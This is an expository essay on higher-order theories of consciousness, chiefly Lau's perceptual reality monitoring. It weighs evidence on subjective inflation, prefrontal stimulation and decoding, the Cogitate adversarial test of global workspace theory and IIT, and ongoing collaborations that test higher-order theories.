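Higher-order theorists disagree about what the second representation does. For Rosenthal, it is a person's thought that they are seeing red, and it makes the first-order perception of red conscious. Brown's theory, HOROR (short for "higher-order representation of a representation"), has a similar structure, but the higher-order representation is itself the conscious experience. In HOROR there is something it is like to be in the higher-order state, although the person is not aware of being in it, so the usual statement that higher-order states are not conscious needs qualifying.

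Lau developed his version, perceptual reality monitoring, in his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*, and Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* explains how it might work. Suppose that neurons in visual cortex fire in the pattern that normally stands for a red dot. A red dot may have caused this, but memory, expectation or random firing can produce similar activity. The brain therefore needs a process, the "discriminator", that estimates where the signal came from. Lau's version doesn't require a thought or a second description of red. He took the idea of a discriminator from machine-learning systems in which one network generates images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

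Some signals are too weak or too brief to reach the discriminator. For the rest, it combines several cues, including how far the activity exceeds the usual noise, how predictable it is, and whether it changes with the person's intentions, as imagery does. It then produces a pointer and a tag. In computing, a pointer gives the address of some information without copying it. The output therefore means "the signal at this address reflects the world right now", and the redness stays in visual cortex. The brain's belief-forming systems follow the pointer, and the person becomes strongly inclined to believe there is a red dot. This inclination persists even if the person knows better, which would explain why illusions still look convincing after someone has explained them.

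The discriminator tags signals correctly in ordinary perception, but in a hallucination it wrongly tags noise or self-generated activity as real. Blindsight would be the opposite error. Michel suggests that damage to primary visual cortex weakens both signals and background noise, but that the discriminator keeps using its old estimate of the noise and so rejects signals that are good enough to guide a correct guess.

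Imagery is harder to explain. The discriminator should label it as internally generated, but people are conscious of what they imagine, so this label cannot have the same effect as the label for noise. In a review that shares the book's title, *In Consciousness We Trust*, Phillips and Simon Brown (not Richard Brown) ask whether a single process could assign separate labels for perception, memory, imagination and noise. They also ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex tell signals from noise, since their senses are presumably just as noisy.

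The same difficulty limits some recent evidence. Nakamura and Lau's *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (2025) discusses an experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues on how people decide whether a stimulus is present or only imagined. The decision depended on signals in a visual area, the fusiform gyrus, that higher brain regions monitor. This is good evidence for a reality monitor. But people are conscious of both what they see and what they imagine, so telling the two apart is different from making either conscious.

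Lau's version takes on some of the risk of being proved wrong that the 2019 paper avoided. Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes him as saying that the mechanism probably lies in the mammalian PFC. Michel adds that prefrontal activity should then show whether someone is conscious of a stimulus, though not necessarily what the stimulus is, because the PFC holds only the pointer.

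### When the two levels disagree

Any theory with two levels of representation has to deal with cases in which the levels conflict. Suppose the first level represents green and the second represents the person as seeing red. Whichever color the person experiences, the level that represents the other color seems irrelevant. Lau and Brown (2019) compare the possible answers in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* One is a "joint determination" view, on which the higher-order state only refers to a first-order state, which supplies the detail. Perceptual reality monitoring works this way.

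| View | First level green, second level red | No first-order state at all |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal's higher-order thought | Red | A full experience of red |
| HOROR | Red | A full experience of red, which is the higher-order state itself |
| Joint determination | No conflict over colour, since only the first level specifies one | A sense of seeing something, with no specific content |

The philosopher Ned Block, who defends a first-order theory, focuses on the "empty" case in the last column. According to the transitivity principle, a first-order state becomes conscious when the person is aware of being in it. In the empty case there is no such state, and a state that does not exist cannot be conscious. Block concludes that the principle is wrong.

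Rosenthal replies that the nonexistent state is conscious in the sense that the higher-order thought describes it, much as someone can have beliefs about a letter that nobody wrote. Lau and Brown report that some readers find this sensible and others find it unacceptable. HOROR avoids the puzzle by identifying the experience with the higher-order state, which does exist. But it implies that first-order perceptions are never phenomenally conscious, even in normal vision. Joint determination keeps them conscious in normal vision, but Lau and Brown concede that it explains less. A thought that one is in pain at least suggests why one seems to be in pain, whereas it is hard to see why merely pointing at a state should make it feel like anything.

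Lau and Brown then argue that nearly empty cases really occur. Their most dramatic example is the rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome that Lau and Rosenthal used in 2011 against recurrent processing theory. The patients can precisely describe the faces and objects they hallucinate, and they know that these aren't real. Lau and Brown think it would be outlandish to say that these patients only believe they are having visual experiences.

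The case is empty, however, only if first-order vision depends on primary visual cortex. Lau and Brown think the visual areas that survived in these patients are a more plausible location for first-order representations. On joint determination, the kind of theory Lau prefers, the patients must have some first-order representations left, because otherwise they could not name what they see. That theory is therefore incompatible with the assumption that first-order vision depends on primary visual cortex.

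### Subjective inflation

Lau and Brown's other examples come from healthy people. Colour and detail seem to extend across the whole visual field, although the eye and early visual cortex process much less of both at the edges. Lau and Brown propose that the higher-order level overestimates what the first-order level contains, an effect called subjective inflation. It differs from "filling in", in which visual cortex itself supplies the missing detail.

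A simple calculation shows how inflation could arise. Suppose a person reports seeing a target whenever an internal signal exceeds 2, and that without a target the signal is random noise with a mean of 0. Attention makes the signal less variable. The unattended target is physically stronger, so that performance is equal with and without attention. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Attended | Unattended |
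|---|---|---|
| Spread of the signal, with or without a target | 1 | 2 |
| Mean signal when a target is present | 1 | 2 |
| d′ (mean divided by spread) | 1 | 1 |
| "Seen" when a target is present (hits) | 16% | 50% |
| "Seen" when no target is present (false alarms) | 2% | 16% |

The person is equally good at telling targets from noise in both places, but says "seen" far more often in the unattended one. The signals there vary more, so more of them exceed the same cut-off.

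Lau and Brown rely on an experiment by Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2011). On each trial, an arrow pointed along one diagonal of a screen, four noisy patches appeared for 367 milliseconds, and a second cue then showed which diagonal to judge. The two cues agreed on 70% of the 960 trials. When the researchers adjusted the contrast to equalise d′, nine volunteers were more willing to report striped targets on the unattended diagonal (p = 0.028). In a second task, volunteers judged which way the stripes tilted, and rated the unattended ones as more visible at equal d′ (p = 0.017). In the best-fitting model, attention roughly halved the spread of the signal.

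Equalising d′ meant giving the unattended targets more contrast, which could itself have made them look clearer. The researchers therefore repeated both tasks with equal contrast. The bias in detection remained at the two faintest of four contrast levels and disappeared at the two strongest. At the highest contrast in the tilt task, volunteers rated the *attended* stripes as more visible. The effect is real but seems to be confined to faint stimuli, so it gives little support to an explanation of why a whole scene in daylight appears rich.

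Block objects that these results may reflect only a bias in how people respond. Brown and colleagues answer that a mere strategy should disappear with training, but the effect persisted when volunteers received feedback after every trial. Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, points out that superstitions also survive a lot of feedback, and nobody thinks they are perceptual. He seems right, because resistance to feedback shows that a bias is hard to control, and a judgement can be as hard to control as an experience.

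Abid also argues that a shift in the cut-off is not evidence about experience if it happens after perception, and is hard to distinguish from filling in if it happens within perception. Knotts, Michel and Odegaard (2020), in *Defending subjective inflation*, reply that inflation just means a difference in subjective ratings when objective performance is equal, so inflation and filling in could in theory each occur without the other. This definition separates the two ideas, but because it is stated in terms of ratings, it doesn't answer Block's question of whether the ratings reflect experience.

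Block also objects that peripheral colour vision is not really poor, since people do well if the experimenter enlarges the stimuli. Brown and colleagues respond that objects do not grow as they move into the periphery, yet the world still looks fairly uniform. That is a fair reply about everyday vision, although Block's point does leave a smaller gap for inflation to explain.

The model assumes that people apply one cut-off to the whole display, but critics have disputed the experiment behind this assumption, as Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*. Lau and Brown call the cut-off higher-order because setting it requires information about the brain's own noise, but a first-order theorist could treat a fixed cut-off as a threshold within visual cortex. Inflation also doesn't always occur in the periphery. *Underconfidence in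 peripheral vision* (2021) reports that participants were underconfident there when they attended to both of the stimuli they were comparing.

It is also unclear how inflation would affect experience. Phillips and Brown distinguish two readings of Lau. On the first, experience at the edge of vision is poor and people mistakenly judge it to be rich. On the second, the discriminator applies a lenient standard and tags weak signals as real, so experience is rich but unreliable. Lau's theory fits the second reading better, since the tag is what makes a signal conscious. Yet the 2019 paper says that people may experience rich detail "when in fact their conscious experience lacks this richness", which sounds like the first reading.

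The ambiguity matters for an experiment by George Sperling in which people briefly saw twelve letters and felt they had seen them all clearly, but could name only about four. Block thinks they experienced more than they could report. Lau and Brown suggest that the higher-order state represented them as seeing twelve clear letters without specifying which. However, people could name any four letters if cued immediately after the display, so the brain must have held information about all twelve. Lau and Brown say this brief memory may have been unconscious, and acknowledge that only further experiments could settle the question.

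### Beyond the global workspace, and beyond vision

Brown and colleagues classify global workspace theory as a first-order theory because a workspace broadcasts the same signal about the world, whereas a higher-order theory requires a new representation about that signal. Broadcasting and higher-order representation usually occur together, and Brown and colleagues say that anyone trying to build a conscious artificial intelligence would need to consider both.

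Brown, Lau and LeDoux look for cases in which experience occurs without broadcast, or broadcast without experience. In peripheral vision, people seem to experience detail that the brain has not broadcast. Some people report no vivid mental images but can still hold shapes in memory for a few seconds and answer questions about them, so the information is widely available without any experience like seeing. Brown and colleagues accept that these cases are not decisive. The first depends on the disputed idea of inflation. Phillips and Brown point out that people in the second case might be using conscious spatial imagery, or something else that is not a picture.

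The paper's most distinctive proposal extends the theory to emotion and memory, which research on consciousness had largely neglected in favour of vision. The main example is fear, which LeDoux studies. Threats can activate the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and set off bodily reactions without people reporting any fear. Electrically stimulating the amygdala often produces these reactions but rarely the feeling, and patients with damage to it can still report being afraid. Brown and colleagues infer that the amygdala's response is a lower-order state and that conscious fear requires a higher-order representation, which draws on memory and on concepts of oneself and of danger. They suggest that this is why drugs chosen for their effects on animals' defensive behaviour have relieved people's anxiety less than researchers hoped.

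The evidence suggests that amygdala activity and felt fear are different things. It does not show that felt fear requires a higher-order state, since a workspace theorist could say that fear becomes conscious when the amygdala's signal reaches the rest of the brain. The drugs' disappointing results could also have many other explanations. Lau's own theory helps little here because it concerns sensory signals and, as Phillips and Brown note, it is unclear what reality monitoring would be for states that are not perceptual.

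The extension also complicates the anatomy. Some of the areas that send information about memory and emotion to the higher-order network are themselves in the PFC, and Brown and colleagues suggest that these areas may count as lower-order. If so, prefrontal activity during an emotional experience could belong to either level, and researchers could not tell which from a brain scan alone.

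## Tests of the prefrontal claim from 2020 to 2026

By 2020 many experiments had found prefrontal activity when people consciously perceive something. Researchers disagreed about whether that activity helps produce the experience. They can test this by changing prefrontal activity and checking whether the experience changes too.

### Stimulating the prefrontal cortex

Raccah, Block and Fox (2021) surveyed cases in which researchers had passed current through electrodes inside patients' brains. Block recounts in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* that they found prefrontal stimulation did not reproducibly disturb what patients were perceiving at the time. A patient looking at the doctor's face, for example, went on seeing it as before. Apart from some exceptions, such as sensations of smell, patients treated the stimulation much like a sham trial, in which they heard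 the equipment but received no current.

According to Koch (2020), in *Hot or not*, cortical regions farther from the brain's sensory inputs and motor outputs are less likely to contribute to consciousness. Much of the lateral PFC would then contribute little. But the stimulation data show only how often patients notice an effect, and defenders of the PFC deny that this measures what a region contributes. Parts of the temporal and parietal cortex are also far from the sensory inputs, so the pattern does not simply separate the front of the brain from the back.

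Defenders mainly reply, as they did in 2017, that the PFC spreads its representations over many intermixed neurons, so a current there would not create a coherent image. Block accepts this, but thinks it doesn't explain why the current doesn't change what the patient already sees. If experience depended on prefrontal pointers of the kind in Lau's theory, a current might weaken a pointer, so that the face faded, or redirect it, so that the patient saw something else. Block knows of no such reports. He treats this null result with caution, partly because the current might also have impaired the patients' ability to report a change. Nobody knows how much tissue a pointer occupies, so nobody can say how large an effect to expect.

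Michel argues in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex* that patients' spontaneous remarks are a poor test. Depending on the study, between 19% and 88% of patients who had lost half of their visual field were unaware of the loss. If a current briefly caused neglect, a failure to respond to things on one side, the patient might well say nothing. Two groups induced neglect by stimulating fibre bundles, one of which ends in the lateral PFC, and detected it only because they had asked the patients to mark the middle of a line. These cases are a good reason to combine stimulation with tasks, but they don't show that the PFC was responsible, because a current in a fibre bundle affects the regions at both ends.

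Michel also argues that spontaneous reports could never refute a prefrontal theory. On a higher-order theory, a patient who reports seeing red is aware of seeing red, so whatever mechanism produces that awareness must still be working. This supports the theory's account of what the mechanism does, but not a claim about where it is. If a theorist has specified in advance which brain tissue the mechanism needs, and a patient without that tissue still reports seeing red, the report is evidence against the claim about location.

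Other interventions do affect what subjects detect. Michel cites an experiment in which a magnetic pulse over the frontal eye field, a region involved in directing gaze, helped people detect a stimulus they would otherwise have missed. The pulse came 40 milliseconds before the stimulus. When monkeys with damage to this region in one hemisphere faced a threatening object on each side, they responded only to the one on the damaged side. Drugs acting on the acetylcholine system reversed anaesthesia in rats when researchers applied them to the PFC, but not to two parietal sites.

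These results show that the PFC can influence perception and wakefulness. Boly's side can accept all of them, because it counts attention and arousal as background conditions. The results give little support to higher-order theories in particular, because Lau's argument requires awareness to change while performance stays the same, and the magnetic pulse improved performance. Michel acknowledges that if feedback from the PFC is necessary for experience, researchers will still have to establish whether it is part of the experience or only one of its causes.

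### Too much and too little

The other main line of evidence comes from decoding, in which researchers try to infer what someone perceives from their brain activity. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) recorded from the PFC of monkeys during binocular rivalry between patterns moving in different directions. The monkeys had no task, and their eye movements indicated which pattern they were seeing. The researchers could decode the perceived direction from prefrontal activity, and the same decoder worked when the patterns actually alternated on the screen.

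Block argues that such results show both too much and too little to support prefrontal theories. They show too much because these theories don't need the PFC to contain perceptual content. Michel distinguishes theories in which the PFC makes a new representation of what is seen from those in which it recruits the existing representation in sensory cortex. He suggests that in a recruitment theory the PFC is like a complicated light switch, which shows whether the light is on but not what it illuminates. Lau's theory is a recruitment theory, so failure to decode perceptual content from the PFC would not refute it.

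Block thinks higher-order theorists have good reason to prefer pointers, because a second copy of the content creates problems. For example, people can think that they are seeing a surface as pure red and pure green all over, but the thought doesn't produce the experience. To have the experience, they need a device that tracks their eyes and keeps the image on the same part of the retina. The example is weaker than Block suggests, because higher-order theorists already exclude thoughts that people reach by conscious inference, and they can say that the brain never forms the right kind of thought about red and green without the device.

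Decoding a stimulus from PFC activity is not enough to establish the prefrontal claim, because the activity may represent thoughts about the stimulus. A monkey with nothing to do might notice that the pattern has changed direction, which Block calls the "bored monkey" problem. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues considered it unlikely that bored monkeys would have such regular thoughts. Michel agrees, because the monkey would need a thought specific to the new direction at every switch. Block replies that the brain may categorise the direction automatically, without deliberate reflection. Michel himself mentions a similar possibility, that the PFC might automatically compute confidence in each percept.

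Bellet and colleagues showed ten pictures per second, a rate that might seem to leave no time for thought, and could decode each picture from the PFC 60 milliseconds after it appeared. Block answers that activity this early belongs to the first sweep of signals through the brain, which is unconscious. He adds that at such speeds each picture masks the previous one poorly, so the brain probably goes on processing a picture after the next one appears.

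Block's best evidence for the problem comes from a study of people by Sergent and colleagues, who played French vowels in noise while recording electrical activity from the scalp. When listeners had to identify the vowels, a vowel near the threshold of hearing either set off widespread activity 250 to 700 milliseconds after it began or largely failed to, with few cases in between. This activity predicted whether listeners reported hearing the vowel. In other sessions the vowels were irrelevant, and the experimenters sometimes asked what was on the listener's mind. Listeners chose "the sound" only 19% of the time, and 33% of the time for the clearest vowels. Widespread activity also predicted that answer, and it still included part of the PFC.

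A sound can be audible without being on someone's mind, so the activity may reflect thinking about the vowel. Block points out that at some noise levels people identified about 95% of the vowels when asked to, yet mostly gave other answers when the vowels were irrelevant. He suggests that they still heard the vowels in the background, which is possible. But accuracy when people are listening for a vowel doesn't show that they hear it when they are doing something else, and a defender of the PFC can say that they didn't hear it. The experiment makes the bored monkey problem realistic, but it doesn't show that the problem explains the monkey data.

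### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test so far compared two other theories, global workspace theory and integrated information theory (IIT). *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues in the Cogitate Consortium, reported an experiment designed with the leading proponents of both. The two camps agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. *Nature* published the results in April 2025.

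The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and false fonts (unfamiliar letter-like shapes), each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few rare targets, so in any block only some categories were relevant to the task. The teams used functional MRI with 120 people and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, with 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Decoders had to work across tasks. For instance, a decoder trained to tell faces from objects when they were irrelevant had to do the same when they were relevant.

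| Content | Posterior cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Face or object (chance 50%) | Over 95% with electrodes, for about as long as the picture lasted; about 75% with MRI | About 70% with electrodes, only at around 0.2–0.4 seconds; about 60% with MRI |
| Direction a face was turned (chance 33%) | About 95% with electrodes, 75% with MEG, 45% with MRI | Nothing with electrodes or MRI; 35% with MEG, possibly leaking from posterior areas |
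| Which individual item it was (electrodes) | Sustained for objects, letters and false fonts, but not for faces | Nothing |

Participants could clearly see which way a face was turned, yet there was little or no sign of this in the prefrontal cortex. This is a problem for global workspace theory if the workspace has to broadcast everything a person experiences. The theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 showed both bursts. The method could detect this pattern, since it found both bursts at ten sites in visual cortex.

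IIT did better on duration, since some posterior electrodes, though only 25 of 657, stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. But information about the direction of a face faded after half a second even in posterior cortex. IIT also predicted sustained high-frequency synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces or objects. The consortium found only brief synchrony at low frequencies, and considered this the most direct challenge to the theory. The electrode evidence on synchrony was limited, because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the PFC.

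### What Cogitate implies for Lau's theory

Ferrante and colleagues say that the missing prefrontal content also challenges higher-order theories on which the PFC supplies the content of experience. They exempt theories on which the PFC only makes posterior content conscious. They cite the 2019 paper by Brown, Lau and LeDoux as an example of the first group, but that paper covers several theories, and Lau's own is closer to the second group.

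This result is a bigger problem for HOROR. If the higher-order state is the experience, it should represent everything the person experiences, including which way a face is turned. Rosenthal's theory has the same difficulty. Defenders of either theory could say that the relevant prefrontal code is too fine for these methods to detect, since they did not record single neurons, or that some higher-order states are outside the PFC. Perceptual reality monitoring needs neither defence, because a pointer to the face doesn't have to specify which way the face is turned.

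The theory also fits the finding that adding prefrontal data to posterior data did not help the decoders, which is what one would expect if the PFC held only pointers. But IIT and global workspace theory allow for this too, so it doesn't favour Lau. The PFC did distinguish faces from objects, but this isn't a problem for him either, because, as Block suggests, the PFC might represent abstract categories while pointers supply the details. This makes the theory compatible with the data but harder to test, since almost any mixture of decoding successes and failures would then fit it.

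The timing is harder to explain. Participants presumably saw each picture for as long as it was shown, but the prefrontal cortex carried information about its category only briefly. If a perception is conscious only while a tag marks it as real, something in the brain has to keep the tag in place for the full 1.5 seconds. Perhaps the discriminator sets the tag once and it persists without much further activity, or perhaps a few scattered neurons maintain it. The experiment didn't test either idea. Block notes that some researchers take seriously the stranger possibility that people are conscious of a steady picture only in brief samples, even if they report otherwise.

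The Cogitate experiment could not test Lau's central claim, which is about what distinguishes conscious from unconscious perception. Every picture was easy to see, so there were no unconscious perceptions to compare with the conscious ones. Ferrante and colleagues chose clear pictures so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on weak signals, and this suited the theories they were testing.

Lau was one of *Nature*'s reviewers, and he posted his negative review online in August 2023 under the title *Where is the "posterior hot zone"?* According to The New York Times (2025), he objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each theory. He doubted that the project "really tests the theories in a meaningful way". Lau also helped write the September 2023 open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called IIT pseudoscience.

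Lau's objection has some force, although he has a rival theory to defend. Almost every theory, including his own, predicts that visual cortex contains information about what people see, so finding it there gives little support to IIT in particular. Ferrante and colleagues partly concede this in the published paper, where they treat posterior decoding as non-critical for IIT and acknowledge that many theories share the prediction. In their defence, they had registered the predictions with the theorists' agreement, and the finding that prefrontal data added nothing held under several definitions of the PFC. The objection also applies less to the failed prediction about synchrony, which is more specific to IIT. Even so, Lau told the newspaper in 2025 that he did not get the impression the challenges had "done anything to the theories".

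### Experiments aimed at higher-order theories

A separate collaboration tests Lau's theory and Brown's HOROR against recurrent processing theory, represented by Victor Lamme. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *An Adversarial Collaboration to Test Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories* lists a $3.23 million grant starting in December 2020, with the neuroscientist Biyu Jade He as director. Block and the philosopher David Chalmers are also involved. The foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) describes the collaboration's two experiments.

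One project, led by Rachel Denison and Megan Peters, tests for subjective inflation in peripheral vision and whether activity in visual cortex follows experience once performance is equal. Higher-order theorists would lose one of their main arguments if there is no inflation, but inflation that visual cortex doesn't account for would be hard to explain with recurrent processing theory. The brain scans matter because ratings alone cannot rule out the response bias that Block suspected.

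Early behavioural results favoured inflation. Even Block said of inflation, "as we are showing, it is true". Biyu Jade He more cautiously described the results as "weakly supporting the higher-order theory" but not conclusive. In February 2025 scanning was still under way, and she hoped to complete both experiments that year.

The other experiment, which she leads with Jan Brascamp, uses slow change blindness, in which part of a picture changes so gradually that many observers never notice. It tests whether prefrontal activity still follows conscious perception after the researchers control for the thinking that comes later. The result would count against first-order theories if the activity still follows perception, and against higher-order theories if it does not.

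In three preliminary experiments, observers who missed the change had at least two memories of the picture. One was detailed but short-lived, and the other lasted longer but was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. The team concluded that people may miss slow changes even if they compare what they remember with what they see, because neither memory is good enough. This explains why observers missed the change but doesn't show what they experienced. On Block's view, they may have seen the changing colours without conceptualising them in a way that allowed comparison, while higher-order theorists tend to think their experience was sparse from the start.

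The same uncertainty affects the main experiment. Suppose the picture slowly turns from red to green, and activity in visual cortex changes with it but activity in the PFC does not. This counts against higher-order theories only if the observer's experience also turned green, which is uncertain because the observer hasn't noticed any change. The result would affect the two higher-order theories differently. HOROR requires the higher-order state to change whenever the experience does. In Lau's theory, the pointer could stay the same while the content it points to changed, unless red and green involve different neurons and so need different addresses.

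Another collaboration, ETHOS, compares higher-order theories with one another. It asks whether higher-order representations are "rich" or "sparse", and whether they can misrepresent the first-order state. Evidence that they are much coarser than experience would count against HOROR and Rosenthal's theory. If they instead copied everything a person sees in detail, Lau's pointers would be unnecessary. The most telling result on misrepresentation would be to find a person whose experience of colour followed the higher-order state when visual cortex represented a different colour. That would contradict both first-order theories and Lau's. Block says that nobody has yet produced a convincing case of this.
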